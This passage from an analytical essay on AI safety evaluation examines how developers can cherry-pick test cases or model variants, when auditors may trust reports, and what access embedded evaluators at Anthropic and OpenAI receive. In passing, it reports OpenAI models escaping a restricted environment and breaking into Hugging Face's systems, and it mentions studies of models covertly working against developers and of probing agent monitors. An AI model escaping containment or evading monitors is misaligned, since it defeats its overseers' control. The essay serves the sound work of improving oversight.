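| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Most variants the lead survives | After allowing for error in the estimated inputs |
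|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

This lead would survive 27 variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the extra allowance. Yang and Chen found the lowest pairwise correlation in each family of public models, using the leaderboard's own scoring, and the highest of these was 0.79. A developer's private variants might be more closely correlated, but nobody outside the developer can check.

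Most leads on this leaderboard were too small for hidden variants to matter. A model's typical lead over the next-ranked model from another developer was 0.17 standard errors. Only three of the 394 leads in the audit had any statistical support that hidden selection could undermine. The next table shows these three, with two claims from a newer version of the leaderboard.

| Claim | Lead in standard errors | If there were 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56 |
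|---|---|---|
| Original leaderboard, rank 1 | 2.61 | Falls |
| Original leaderboard, rank 2 | 3.26 | Survives a correction that needs no correlation |
| Original leaderboard, rank 3 | 1.81 | Falls, and would fall with only three variants |
| Newer leaderboard, rank 1 | 2.44 | Falls |
| Newer leaderboard, rank 4 | 3.01 | Survives |

The formula doesn't cover the second claim because the model and its rival are too similar for the assumed correlation to make sense. The claim is still statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tries and works however the variants are related. A claim that loses significance after correction may still be true, and the loss is no evidence that the developer tested hidden variants.

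Even someone with all the variants could easily use the wrong correlation. In one family of small models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions but 0.46 for the overall score. The score gave equal weight to a test of 14,042 questions and a mathematics test of 1,319 questions, so most of the random variation came from the shorter test, on which the models agreed much less. When Yang and Chen also treated the choice of subjects in the longer test as random, the correlation for the overall score rose to 0.92. An auditor therefore has to decide which sources of variation count as luck before interpreting the curve.

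The method also assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any scores. If the developer used the first results to train better-scoring variants, the guarantee no longer holds. This restriction is serious because developers often use test results to improve their models.

### What a safety pass mark would need

A safety test usually compares a system with a fixed limit rather than with another system. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a system fails fewer than 5% of the cases in a pool. If the developer tests one version on randomly drawn cases, 59 passes without a failure are enough, because a system that fails 5% of the pool would pass all 59 less than 5% of the time. But if the developer tests 27 versions that each fail 5%, and their results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one will pass all 59.

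The Bonferroni correction deals with this and requires relatively few extra test cases. The regulator would need to ask for 123 straight passes to allow for 27 versions, or 194 to allow for 1,000. These numbers hold however similar the versions are, so the regulator doesn't need the correlation that Yang and Chen's curve requires, though knowing it would reduce the number of cases needed. For rare failures, an analysis should also count failures directly, because a bell curve is a poor approximation when the expected number of failures is close to zero.

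However, the regulator would need a reliable upper limit on the number of versions, and a record showing that the developer had finalized them all before seeing any results. A version trained on the cases that earlier versions failed might pass them without being any safer in general. Yang and Chen ask leaderboards to collect similar records, but warn that a declared count doesn't prove that the developer followed the procedure. They also suggest using fresh data to keep choosing a model separate from measuring its performance.

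The calculation also assumes that the developer reports every result for the chosen version. If the developer can drop failed cases, a single system that fails 5% of the time can produce 194 passes from about 204 cases. Asking for more passes therefore gives almost no protection against hidden failures, even though it works well against hidden versions.

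## Can trust in the evaluator justify reliance without inspection?

If an auditor can't tell from the results how the developer chose them, the auditor might instead consider who produced them. Patients rely on this kind of trust when they take pills without reading the trials, as do drivers when they cross bridges without seeing the engineer's calculations. If they are right to do so, there must be some reason not to trust an AI safety report in the same way.

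### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He thinks someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and many co-authors on such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

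*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes Hardwig's claim that a layperson who relies on an expert has no evidence. The auditor's problem is the same whether or not Hardwig is right about this. Hardwig says a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. A hospital may trust the auditor, but the auditor has only 100 replies. If the developer ran 400 cases, only the developer knows about the other 300, so the chain ends with the developer. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome.

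He worries less about bias among scientists, because their colleagues can test their arguments and will detect the bias. One of the physicists expected another group to produce a much better measurement within three years. No rival laboratory can check a developer's private choice of test cases in this way.

The auditor is also ignorant for a different reason from Hardwig's layperson, who may be unable to understand the evidence even with all of it to hand. (Hardwig doubts that he could ever master the mathematics behind relativity.) An auditor who can score 100 replies can score 400, but the developer decides whether they get access to them. Hardwig's best argument for deference, that laypeople do worse when they think for themselves, therefore has little force here.

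### Does a hearer need a reason to trust?

Philosophers disagree about whether people may believe what they are told by default. Tyler Burge thinks a person is entitled to accept anything that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He calls this the Acceptance Principle. C. A. J. Coady (1992) also defends trust in other people's word, and considers the ideal of "autonomous knowledge" an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains one of his arguments. To confirm that Alice tells the truth I may need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's I may need Carly's, so I can never establish that people are generally reliable without already trusting someone's word.

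Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can justify trusting everyone, but she thinks a hearer only has to assess the particular speaker on the particular occasion. The hearer must stay alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Without such signs, they may assume that the speaker is sincere, but they may assume competence only on everyday subjects, such as where the speaker works or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

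Both positions have awkward cases. A visitor to a foreign city seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger, which is hard to explain on Fricker's view. Default trust seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on psychological research on lying to argue that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than people who trust blindly. The auditor has even less to monitor, since a written file has no tone of voice.

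The dispute matters less for the 100-case report, because both theories allow the auditor to believe the developer's statement that the system passed these 100 cases. The statement is true and sincere, and the developer is competent to make it. But the auditor is mistaken to conclude that the system rarely fails, because the developer never said so and the auditor's right to believe the developer covers only what the developer said.

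An auditor should therefore ask the developer to state that it ran 100 cases and left none out. On Burge's view, the auditor could then believe this unless they had reason to doubt it. On Fricker's, they would also need to know something about how the developer runs and records its tests. Either way, a developer that had filtered its results could no longer hide this by staying silent and would have to lie. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a similar declaration for every important record in an audit. It would state which population the record came from, whether the observation was complete, and what the tester excluded and why. They would not use a record without this declaration to support any conclusion beyond what the record directly covers.

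### Two auditors with the same file

Imagine two auditors, Ann and Ben, who receive identical files of 100 passes from different developers. Ann's developer drew 100 cases at random and reported them all, while Ben's picked 100 passes from 400 cases. Neither auditor can find out how the cases were selected, and each concludes that the system they are auditing is safe.

Evidentialists hold that what a person is justified in believing depends entirely on their evidence. Ann and Ben have the same evidence, so either both are justified or neither is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives a thought experiment that supports treating them alike. A demon deceives a careful thinker by giving them exactly the experiences they would have in the real world. The thinker's beliefs are false, but many philosophers consider them just as justified as they would be in the real world.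 Ben is like this thinker in that he was unlucky rather than careless.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. This seems to favour Ann alone, though that depends on how one describes the process. Suppose 1,000 developers have safe systems, which fail 1% of cases, and 1,000 have unsafe ones, which fail 20%. As in an earlier example, one in ten developers with safe systems and half of those with unsafe ones filter their results. The rest draw 100 cases at random and report them all. The two groups together produce about 929 clean files.

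| What the auditor does | Number of such files | Share from safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a clean file that was fairly selected | 329 | 100% |
| Trusts a clean file that was filtered | 600 | 17% |
| Trusts a clean file without knowing which kind it is | 929 | 46% |

The process that produced Ann's belief is nearly perfect under the first description, but under the third it is right less than half the time. Only the third describes a policy that an auditor could decide to follow, so it seems the right one for judging whether the auditors should have relied on the file. Neither auditor is justified with these numbers, though both would be if filtering were rare enough.

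Reliabilists have another reason to doubt that Ann is justified. The simplest version of reliabilism counts a reliable clairvoyant's beliefs as justified even when she has strong evidence that she has no such power, and reliabilists usually modify the theory to avoid this result. Ann is in a milder version of the same position, because her file is sound but what she knows about developers gives her reason to doubt it.

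### Is a motive enough to defeat the report?

Philosophers call evidence that removes a justification a defeater and, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. If a man tells me his name is Fritz and a reliable friend says it is Leopold, the friend's word is a rebutting defeater, because it supports the opposite conclusion. If I learn instead that the man is a pathological liar, I have an undercutting defeater. I can no longer rely on his word, though I have no reason to think he has some other name. An outside tester who gets a nerve-agent recipe from the system has a rebutting defeater for the claim that the system is safe. An auditor who discovers 300 hidden cases has an undercutting defeater, and should go back to roughly the opinion they held before reading the file.

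Ann and Ben have found no hidden cases. They know only that their developers wanted good results and had the opportunity to select them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a driver who sits in a parked car with eyes closed, listening to someone describe the passing traffic. The driver then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, so the driver is clearly no longer justified in believing the descriptions. Knowing that a developer had a motive and an opportunity is more like seeing a blindfold sticking out of the speaker's pocket, which gives some reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the speaker was wearing it.

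Motive and opportunity to mislead can't always be enough reason to reject what someone says, because nearly everyone who offers information has some of both. Surgeons profit from operations and job applicants write their own CVs, and we would have to reject most testimony on those grounds. But in some fields there is evidence of how often motive and opportunity lead to distortion. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. The antidepressant trials are harder to explain away, because most of those with disappointing results either went unpublished or looked positive in print.

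Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only remove the right to presume they are trustworthy. For safety reports, a known motive and opportunity to filter the test cases seem enough to remove that presumption, so even someone who accepts Burge's principle would need further evidence before relying on the file. The motive and opportunity don't make the file worthless, but its strength as evidence depends on how likely the auditor thinks filtering is.

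Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If I learn that the man's enemy made up the story about his lying, I can believe that he is called Fritz after all. An auditor can likewise look for evidence that this particular developer reports its tests honestly.

### Track record

Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but can see whether an astronomer's prediction of one comes true. Someone who repeatedly gives correct answers to questions that novices couldn't have answered at the time must know something novices don't.

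A developer's track record can justify trust only if filtering would eventually be exposed. Suppose a developer has published ten safety reports and has never been caught filtering test cases. If each filtered report had a 50% chance of exposure, a developer that always filtered would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going uncaught. If the chance of exposure were 2%, it would have an 82% chance. An honest developer would certainly have a clean record, so this record multiplies the odds that the developer is honest, rather than always filtering, by about 1,000 in the first case but only about 1.2 in the second.

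AI safety reports are probably closer to the second case. Even a safe system fails occasionally, so a customer who suffers a failure learns nothing about how the developer chose its test cases. Similarly, twenty years of accurate scoring would show that the auditor can recognise a pass, but not whether the files they scored were complete.

### Agreement among evaluators

A second auditor who agrees with the first may add a great deal or nothing at all. Let X be the first auditor's verdict that a system is safe, and Y the second auditor's agreement. Their combined likelihood ratio is

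[Pr(X | safe) ÷ Pr(X | unsafe)] × [Pr(Y | X, safe) ÷ Pr(Y | X, unsafe)].

The second bracket measures what the second auditor contributes. If they would be just as likely to agree with a mistaken verdict as with a correct one, the bracket equals 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". His example is a guru's disciple, but five honest and skilful auditors would be in the same position if they all worked from one filtered file, because each would confirm the 100 passes whether or not the system was safe. An auditor adds evidence only if they have some way of noticing an error that the others missed, such as running their own cases.

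David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Even if he is right about disciples and rumours, the five auditors still add nothing, because the file would lead them to the same verdict in either case.

Partial overlap between evaluators also reduces the value of their agreement. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a survey-sampling formula in which n auditors count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, five auditors count as about 1.7, and no number of them counts as more than two. If ρ is 1, as when they all rely on one filtered file, any number counts as one. They also cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent judges. Evaluators who use AI models to score the replies may therefore be less independent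 than they appear.

### Interests and penalties

Goldman thinks that when two people disagree and only one has a reason to lie, a novice should trust the other. Few AI auditors are so clearly disinterested. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many are small organisations that risk depending financially on the companies they assess. New laws may not change this. Connecticut is setting up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would help a company defend itself in court. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers under this and similar proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system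 of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Paying the auditor from public funds would remove one reason for lenient scoring, but even a disinterested auditor would not see the 300 cases that were filtered out of the file. Developers have some interest in safety because an accident could ruin them, but this gives them much more reason to look for failures than to publish the ones they find.

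Penalties can deter filtering if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a clean report is worth $50 million to a developer. If filtering had a 50% chance of being detected, a penalty above $100 million would deter it. If the chance were 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion. The authorities would also have to collect the penalty, and the US government often failed to do so for unreported drug trials. Penalties also do little to stop a developer that filters innocently, like the engineer who rechecked only the failures, because nobody there thinks they are breaking a rule. If the developer never claimed that its report was complete, it may not have broken any rule.

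The Institute for Law & AI suggests compulsory insurance as a better source of incentives. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a financial reason to want accurate reports, so a low premium would be some evidence that a system is safe. But if the insurer based that premium on the same 100 passes, its confidence would add as little evidence as a sixth auditor's.

### Believing a system safe and accepting a report

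An auditor can doubt that a system is safe and still accept the report for a particular decision. Belief is about how likely the system is to be safe, whereas accepting a report means acting as though it were sound. Depending on the purpose, acting that way can be reasonable or reckless. Fricker similarly says of testimony that people are less ready to accept a claim without checking the speaker's credentials when a mistake would have serious consequences.

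Suppose a hospital initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and sees a one-in-ten chance that the developer filtered, whether or not the system is safe. After reading the file, it is 81% confident that the system is safe. It can rely on the report, turn the system down, or pay $100,000 for an inspection that reveals only whether the developer filtered. If the inspection finds filtering, the hospital returns to even odds and turns the system down. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, including the harm from adopting an unsafe system and the benefit lost by rejecting a safe one.

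| Use of the system | Harm if unsafe | Benefit if safe | Cost of relying | Cost of declining | Cost of inspecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting staff rotas | $200,000 | $100,000 | $38,000 | $81,000 | $119,000 |
| Managing the hospital network | $50 million | $1 million | $9.4 million | $810,000 | $290,000 |

The hospital should rely on the report for the rotas but insist on an inspection for the network, even though the evidence and its confidence are the same in both cases. If it could not inspect, relying would be better than declining whenever the odds on safety exceeded the possible harm divided by the benefit. The hospital's odds are about 4.3 to 1, so it could accept a possible harm of up to 4.3 times the benefit. If it put the chance of filtering at one in a hundred, it could accept a possible harm of up to 37 times the benefit.

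The hospital might also count only its own losses. If an attack on the network exposed patients' records, patients would bear much of the harm, and a hospital that ignored that harm could conclude that it didn't need an inspection. A regulator deciding whether to allow the same use should count everyone's losses, so it may have to reject a report that every customer was right to accept.

### Relying on a report for now

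The best argument for provisional reliance is that refusing also has drawbacks, and that a trial can produce evidence the developer didn't select. A hospital that rejects every report it can't inspect still has to write its rotas, perhaps with a method nobody has tested. It would also turn away Ann's honest developer along with Ben's. If it adopts the system on a small scale and stops at the first serious failure, it will soon learn more than it could from the file. A system that fails 20% of cases has only about a 1% chance of handling 20 of them without a failure.

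But a trial only tests the system on the cases that arise in it. Hospital staff don't ask about nerve agents, and an attacker might not try anything until the hospital has connected the system to its whole network. Widespread reliance also rewards secrecy. If customers accept files they can't inspect, Ben's developer can sell a system that failed 60 of 400 cases, while Ann's developer gains nothing by opening its records. One filtered file could mislead a thousand customers. The developer could prevent this by showing someone the missing results, so the risk is harder to excuse than the ordinary risks of trusting an expert.

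Provisional reliance makes sense where ordinary use would quickly expose a bad system and switching it off would undo most of the damage. Drawing up a hospital's staff rotas meets both conditions, but controlling its network meets neither, because the first visible failure might be a successful attack.

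## How much access to the selection process is enough?

Access to the selection process is enough only if it lowers f, the chance that a developer with an unsafe system would have produced the same record, to the level the decision requires. The hospital in the earlier example needs odds on safety better than 50 to 1 before it puts an AI system in charge of its network. A record can multiply the odds by at most 1/f, so a hospital that starts from even odds needs f to be below 2%. For the staff rotas, which required odds of only 2 to 1, f could be almost 50%. Both decisions may need a lower f than this, because a record may multiply the odds by less than 1/f.

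To estimate f, the auditor needs to know what the test pool contained, what rule picked cases and results from it, how many times the developer ran the test and on how many versions, and what the developer excluded and why. The auditor also needs grounds for thinking this account is complete, because somebody could have deleted 60 failures from a log that now shows only 340 passes. None of this requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which developers guard closely. Even months of studying the weights might not reveal that the developer left cases out of its report.

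### What each level of access exposes

An auditor who has only the published results and a way to use the system can rerun the 100 cases, but this does little to expose cherry-picking. So f is at least the share of unsafe developers that cherry-pick and can find 100 cases that their system passes.

A written rule might state that the developer drew 100 cases at random, ran them once and reported every result. A developer that cherry-picked would then have to lie in writing, and a reliable date on the rule would show that nobody rewrote it after seeing the results. The auditor still can't tell whether the developer followed the rule, or how many trial runs it did before writing it. Published reports are unlikely to include trial runs, so although the reporting framework by Reuel and colleagues covers them, their public database leaves them to other systems, such as preregistration. *EvalSafetyGap*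 (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends registering test protocols before running them, but also preserving null results and publishing an itemised record of each version of an evaluation.

Those additions are the start of a selection log, which records every case run, every version tried and every exclusion, with reasons. The auditor would learn from the log that the developer ran 400 cases and that 60 failed. A log can also reveal unintentional bias. It would show that the engineer who investigated only failures made ten corrections, all from fail to pass, and the auditor could then ask for a check of the passes. But the auditor would have to trust the stated reasons. If the developer dropped 20 of the failures because the prompts were "ambiguous", the auditor couldn't tell from the log alone whether they were.

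An auditor with access to the whole pool, including discarded replies, can read those 20 prompts. If all of them are ambiguous, and no others are, the system failed 40 of 380 valid cases, or 10.5%. If none are, it failed 60 of 400, or 15%. The auditor can also look at cases the developer wrote but never ran. However, the pool contains only cases the developer thought of. If those are all blunt requests, even full disclosure wouldn't show how the system handles a dangerous job split into harmless-looking pieces.

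An auditor who can add cases, or draw them from a separate pool, can test for that. But the developer may still choose which version of the model to supply, with which safeguards, and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The public may also be unable to check the auditor's own choice of cases.

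Standing access inside the developer addresses the choice of which model version to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release comes too late. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as well as on the model. An embedded evaluator can see versions being created and dropped, and ask staff which tests they ran. But the evaluator may know little about what happened before they arrived, or about projects outside the agreed scope.

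### How can an auditor know that nothing is missing?

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't make it complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them undetected, from records a system keeps about itself up to records made inside secure hardware. They treat what a record covers as a separate question. In one example, a company that checks web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. Similarly, a developer could sign a log of 100 passes without disclosing 300 other cases.

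Automatic logging solves part of the problem. If the testing software gives each run the next number in a sequence, and records it before anyone sees the result, deleting a failure leaves a gap. A developer who can renumber the log could hide the gap, which is a reason to give an outsider a copy. An engineer can still avoid the log by running the same cases through a different program.

Records of computing power can reveal some runs outside the log, though mostly the large ones. Suppose a company's computers process a billion tokens an hour, and each refusal test uses 5,000. The 300 missing cases would take about five seconds of the company's capacity. If its records were accurate to 1%, it could hide 2,000 such cases in an hour's ordinary work. But if each attempt at a cyberattack exercise used 100 million tokens, 300 unreported attempts would take 30 hours of the company's entire capacity.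 Compute records could also expose a major training run that produced an undisclosed version, but they would be much less likely to reveal a version that differed only in its standing instructions, because making one takes almost no computing power.

An auditor can also check a log against runs recorded elsewhere, such as in engineers' messages, billing records or saved replies. Suppose the developer ran 400 cases and deleted the 60 failures from the log, leaving 340. If the auditor found 20 runs in other records, and these were a fair sample of all 400, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one was missing from the log. Typically, 17 of the 20 would be in the log, which would suggest that it covers 85% of the runs and that the total is 400. With such a small sample, though, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 550. This method fails if whoever removed the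 failures from the log also removed them from the other records.

The auditor may not need an exact count of hidden tests, since a reliable upper limit can be enough to make a report credible. Interviews could help establish that limit. If engineers feel free to talk, a passing remark such as "we ran that set four times last spring" may be more informative than the log.

### What the proposals ask for

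Most proposals for better access cover the model and the company in more detail than how the developer chose its tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an auditor takes on trust. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for leading AI systems. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, which suggests that nobody can yet be sure a determined developer has handed over a complete log.

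Several of the recommendations from Brundage and colleagues would still lower f. Auditors would set their own measures and criteria instead of checking ones the company had picked. They would see governance records and how the company allocates computing power, and would interview staff. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

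Charnock and colleagues propose access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. They consider access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read replies | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models that pose little risk |
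| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

The information column matters most for checking selection, because it includes the developer's internal evaluation results. An evaluator with white-box access and minimal information could retrain the model but would have no record of the tests the developer had already run. Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access to the same version of a model, so that outsiders can repeat a test and developers can't publish only their best runs. Repeating a test exposes a lucky run, but it won't reveal which cases the developer dropped.

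AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An auditor could argue that judging a reported failure rate requires seeing the discarded results, but a developer could reply that the clause refers only to the system.

The same group, the AI Evaluator Forum, goes further in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and to let them talk privately with relevant staff. If those employees can open the full test records, the evaluators could too. The letter also asks each company to have several evaluation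 organisations and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. It doesn't specifically ask for a selection log, and if the company never kept a record of the selection, evaluators with equal access would have none to check.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that a developer would have to grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would have to give the evaluator that reason. This rule would help evaluators check how test cases were selected, because they rarely know in advance which records will matter. The paper also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

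### What the law requires

Legal duties are much vaguer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Under that interpretation, a company could meet the lowest standard while telling evaluators very little about its earlier tests.

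An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Whether the auditor would look for discarded test cases depends on how they interpret the law's requirements.

The US government also has a framework for evaluating leading models but has kept its contents secret. The government released 132 pages after the group Protect Democracy requested the records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. Outsiders therefore can't tell what access government testers get or how they choose their cases.

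### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to resist standing access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and that companies may fear evaluators will discover improprieties that could damage their reputation or cause legal trouble. The assessment also takes staff time. In their earlier paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators working for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Even limited access to a model's internal calculations can reveal details of its design.

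Both papers suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as supervised workspaces, vetting and waiting periods before an evaluator can work for a competitor. One suggested safeguard, "least privilege", conflicts with the search for hidden selection because it gives evaluators only the information that somebody has decided their task requires. An evaluator who may open only the folder for the reported test will never come across the folder for the test that went badly. An index of all the folders would let evaluators see what to ask about, even if they needed permission to open some of them, and would expose fewer secrets than unrestricted access.

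### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described a broader arrangement that gives a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions.

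Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious users and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Compute records are one of the few ways to check whether a test log is complete, so an evaluator may be able to check the log but not publish the evidence. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

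OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Their scope is narrower.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and relevant evaluation results |
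| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good results | First phase covers only that run, but METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with access to "select" tests and no publication of results on internal-only models |

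Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to checking test selection. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, also shows how the assessment itself can have a selection problem. If Transluce sees only some of OpenAI's alignment tests, it needs to know how many others there are and who chose the ones it sees. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That would be a selection log for the assessment, which readers could use to judge how far to trust the result.

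Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He also quotes a restriction that prevents Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent confusion about a casual remark, but an evaluator might also learn about unlogged tests from casual remarks. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain such conditions publicly as essential to the agreement.

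### Access still has to produce evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. A search for rare failures shows how access differs from evidence. An evaluator who can open every record and reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of records. If the problem affects one record in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. An evaluator who reads 300 records that the company chose may learn no more than the auditor with the file of 100 passes.

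METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators had far more access than the public, but not finding something in those six days would have been weak evidence that it wasn't there. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

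An embedded evaluator should therefore report how they searched as well as which records they could open. Readers could estimate what the search might have missed if they knew how many records were examined, who chose them and how many showed a problem. Planting a few known failures in the records without telling the searchers would directly measure how many of them the searchers find.

### What redaction takes away from the public

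Suppose an embedded evaluator finds all 400 cases, reads the 60 failures and concludes that the system is acceptable for some limited use. If the developer then redacts everything except the 100 passes and the conclusion, readers can't check the selection or the evaluator's reasoning, so they have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That may still be a large improvement. If one unsafe system in 50 would get a favourable verdict, the verdict can multiply the odds that the system is safe by as much as 50. The passes alone could multiply them by at most two if half of all developers of unsafe systems filtered their results.

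This happened on a large scale in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

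Even if Anthropic applied that rule honestly, the remaining evidence might be misleading. The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research could well be an example of a method that works, which is also what a competitor would most like to copy. Evidence that a method achieved little would be safer to publish. Redacting commercially sensitive material could therefore unintentionally make the acceleration look weaker in the published evidence than in the full set. Statistically, such redaction isn't ignorable, because what it removes depends on how much AI is actually speeding up research.

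METR's contract gave it some protection by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and it could disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with these protections, other experts can't see the redacted evidence, and they might have interpreted it differently. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves very uncertain about it.

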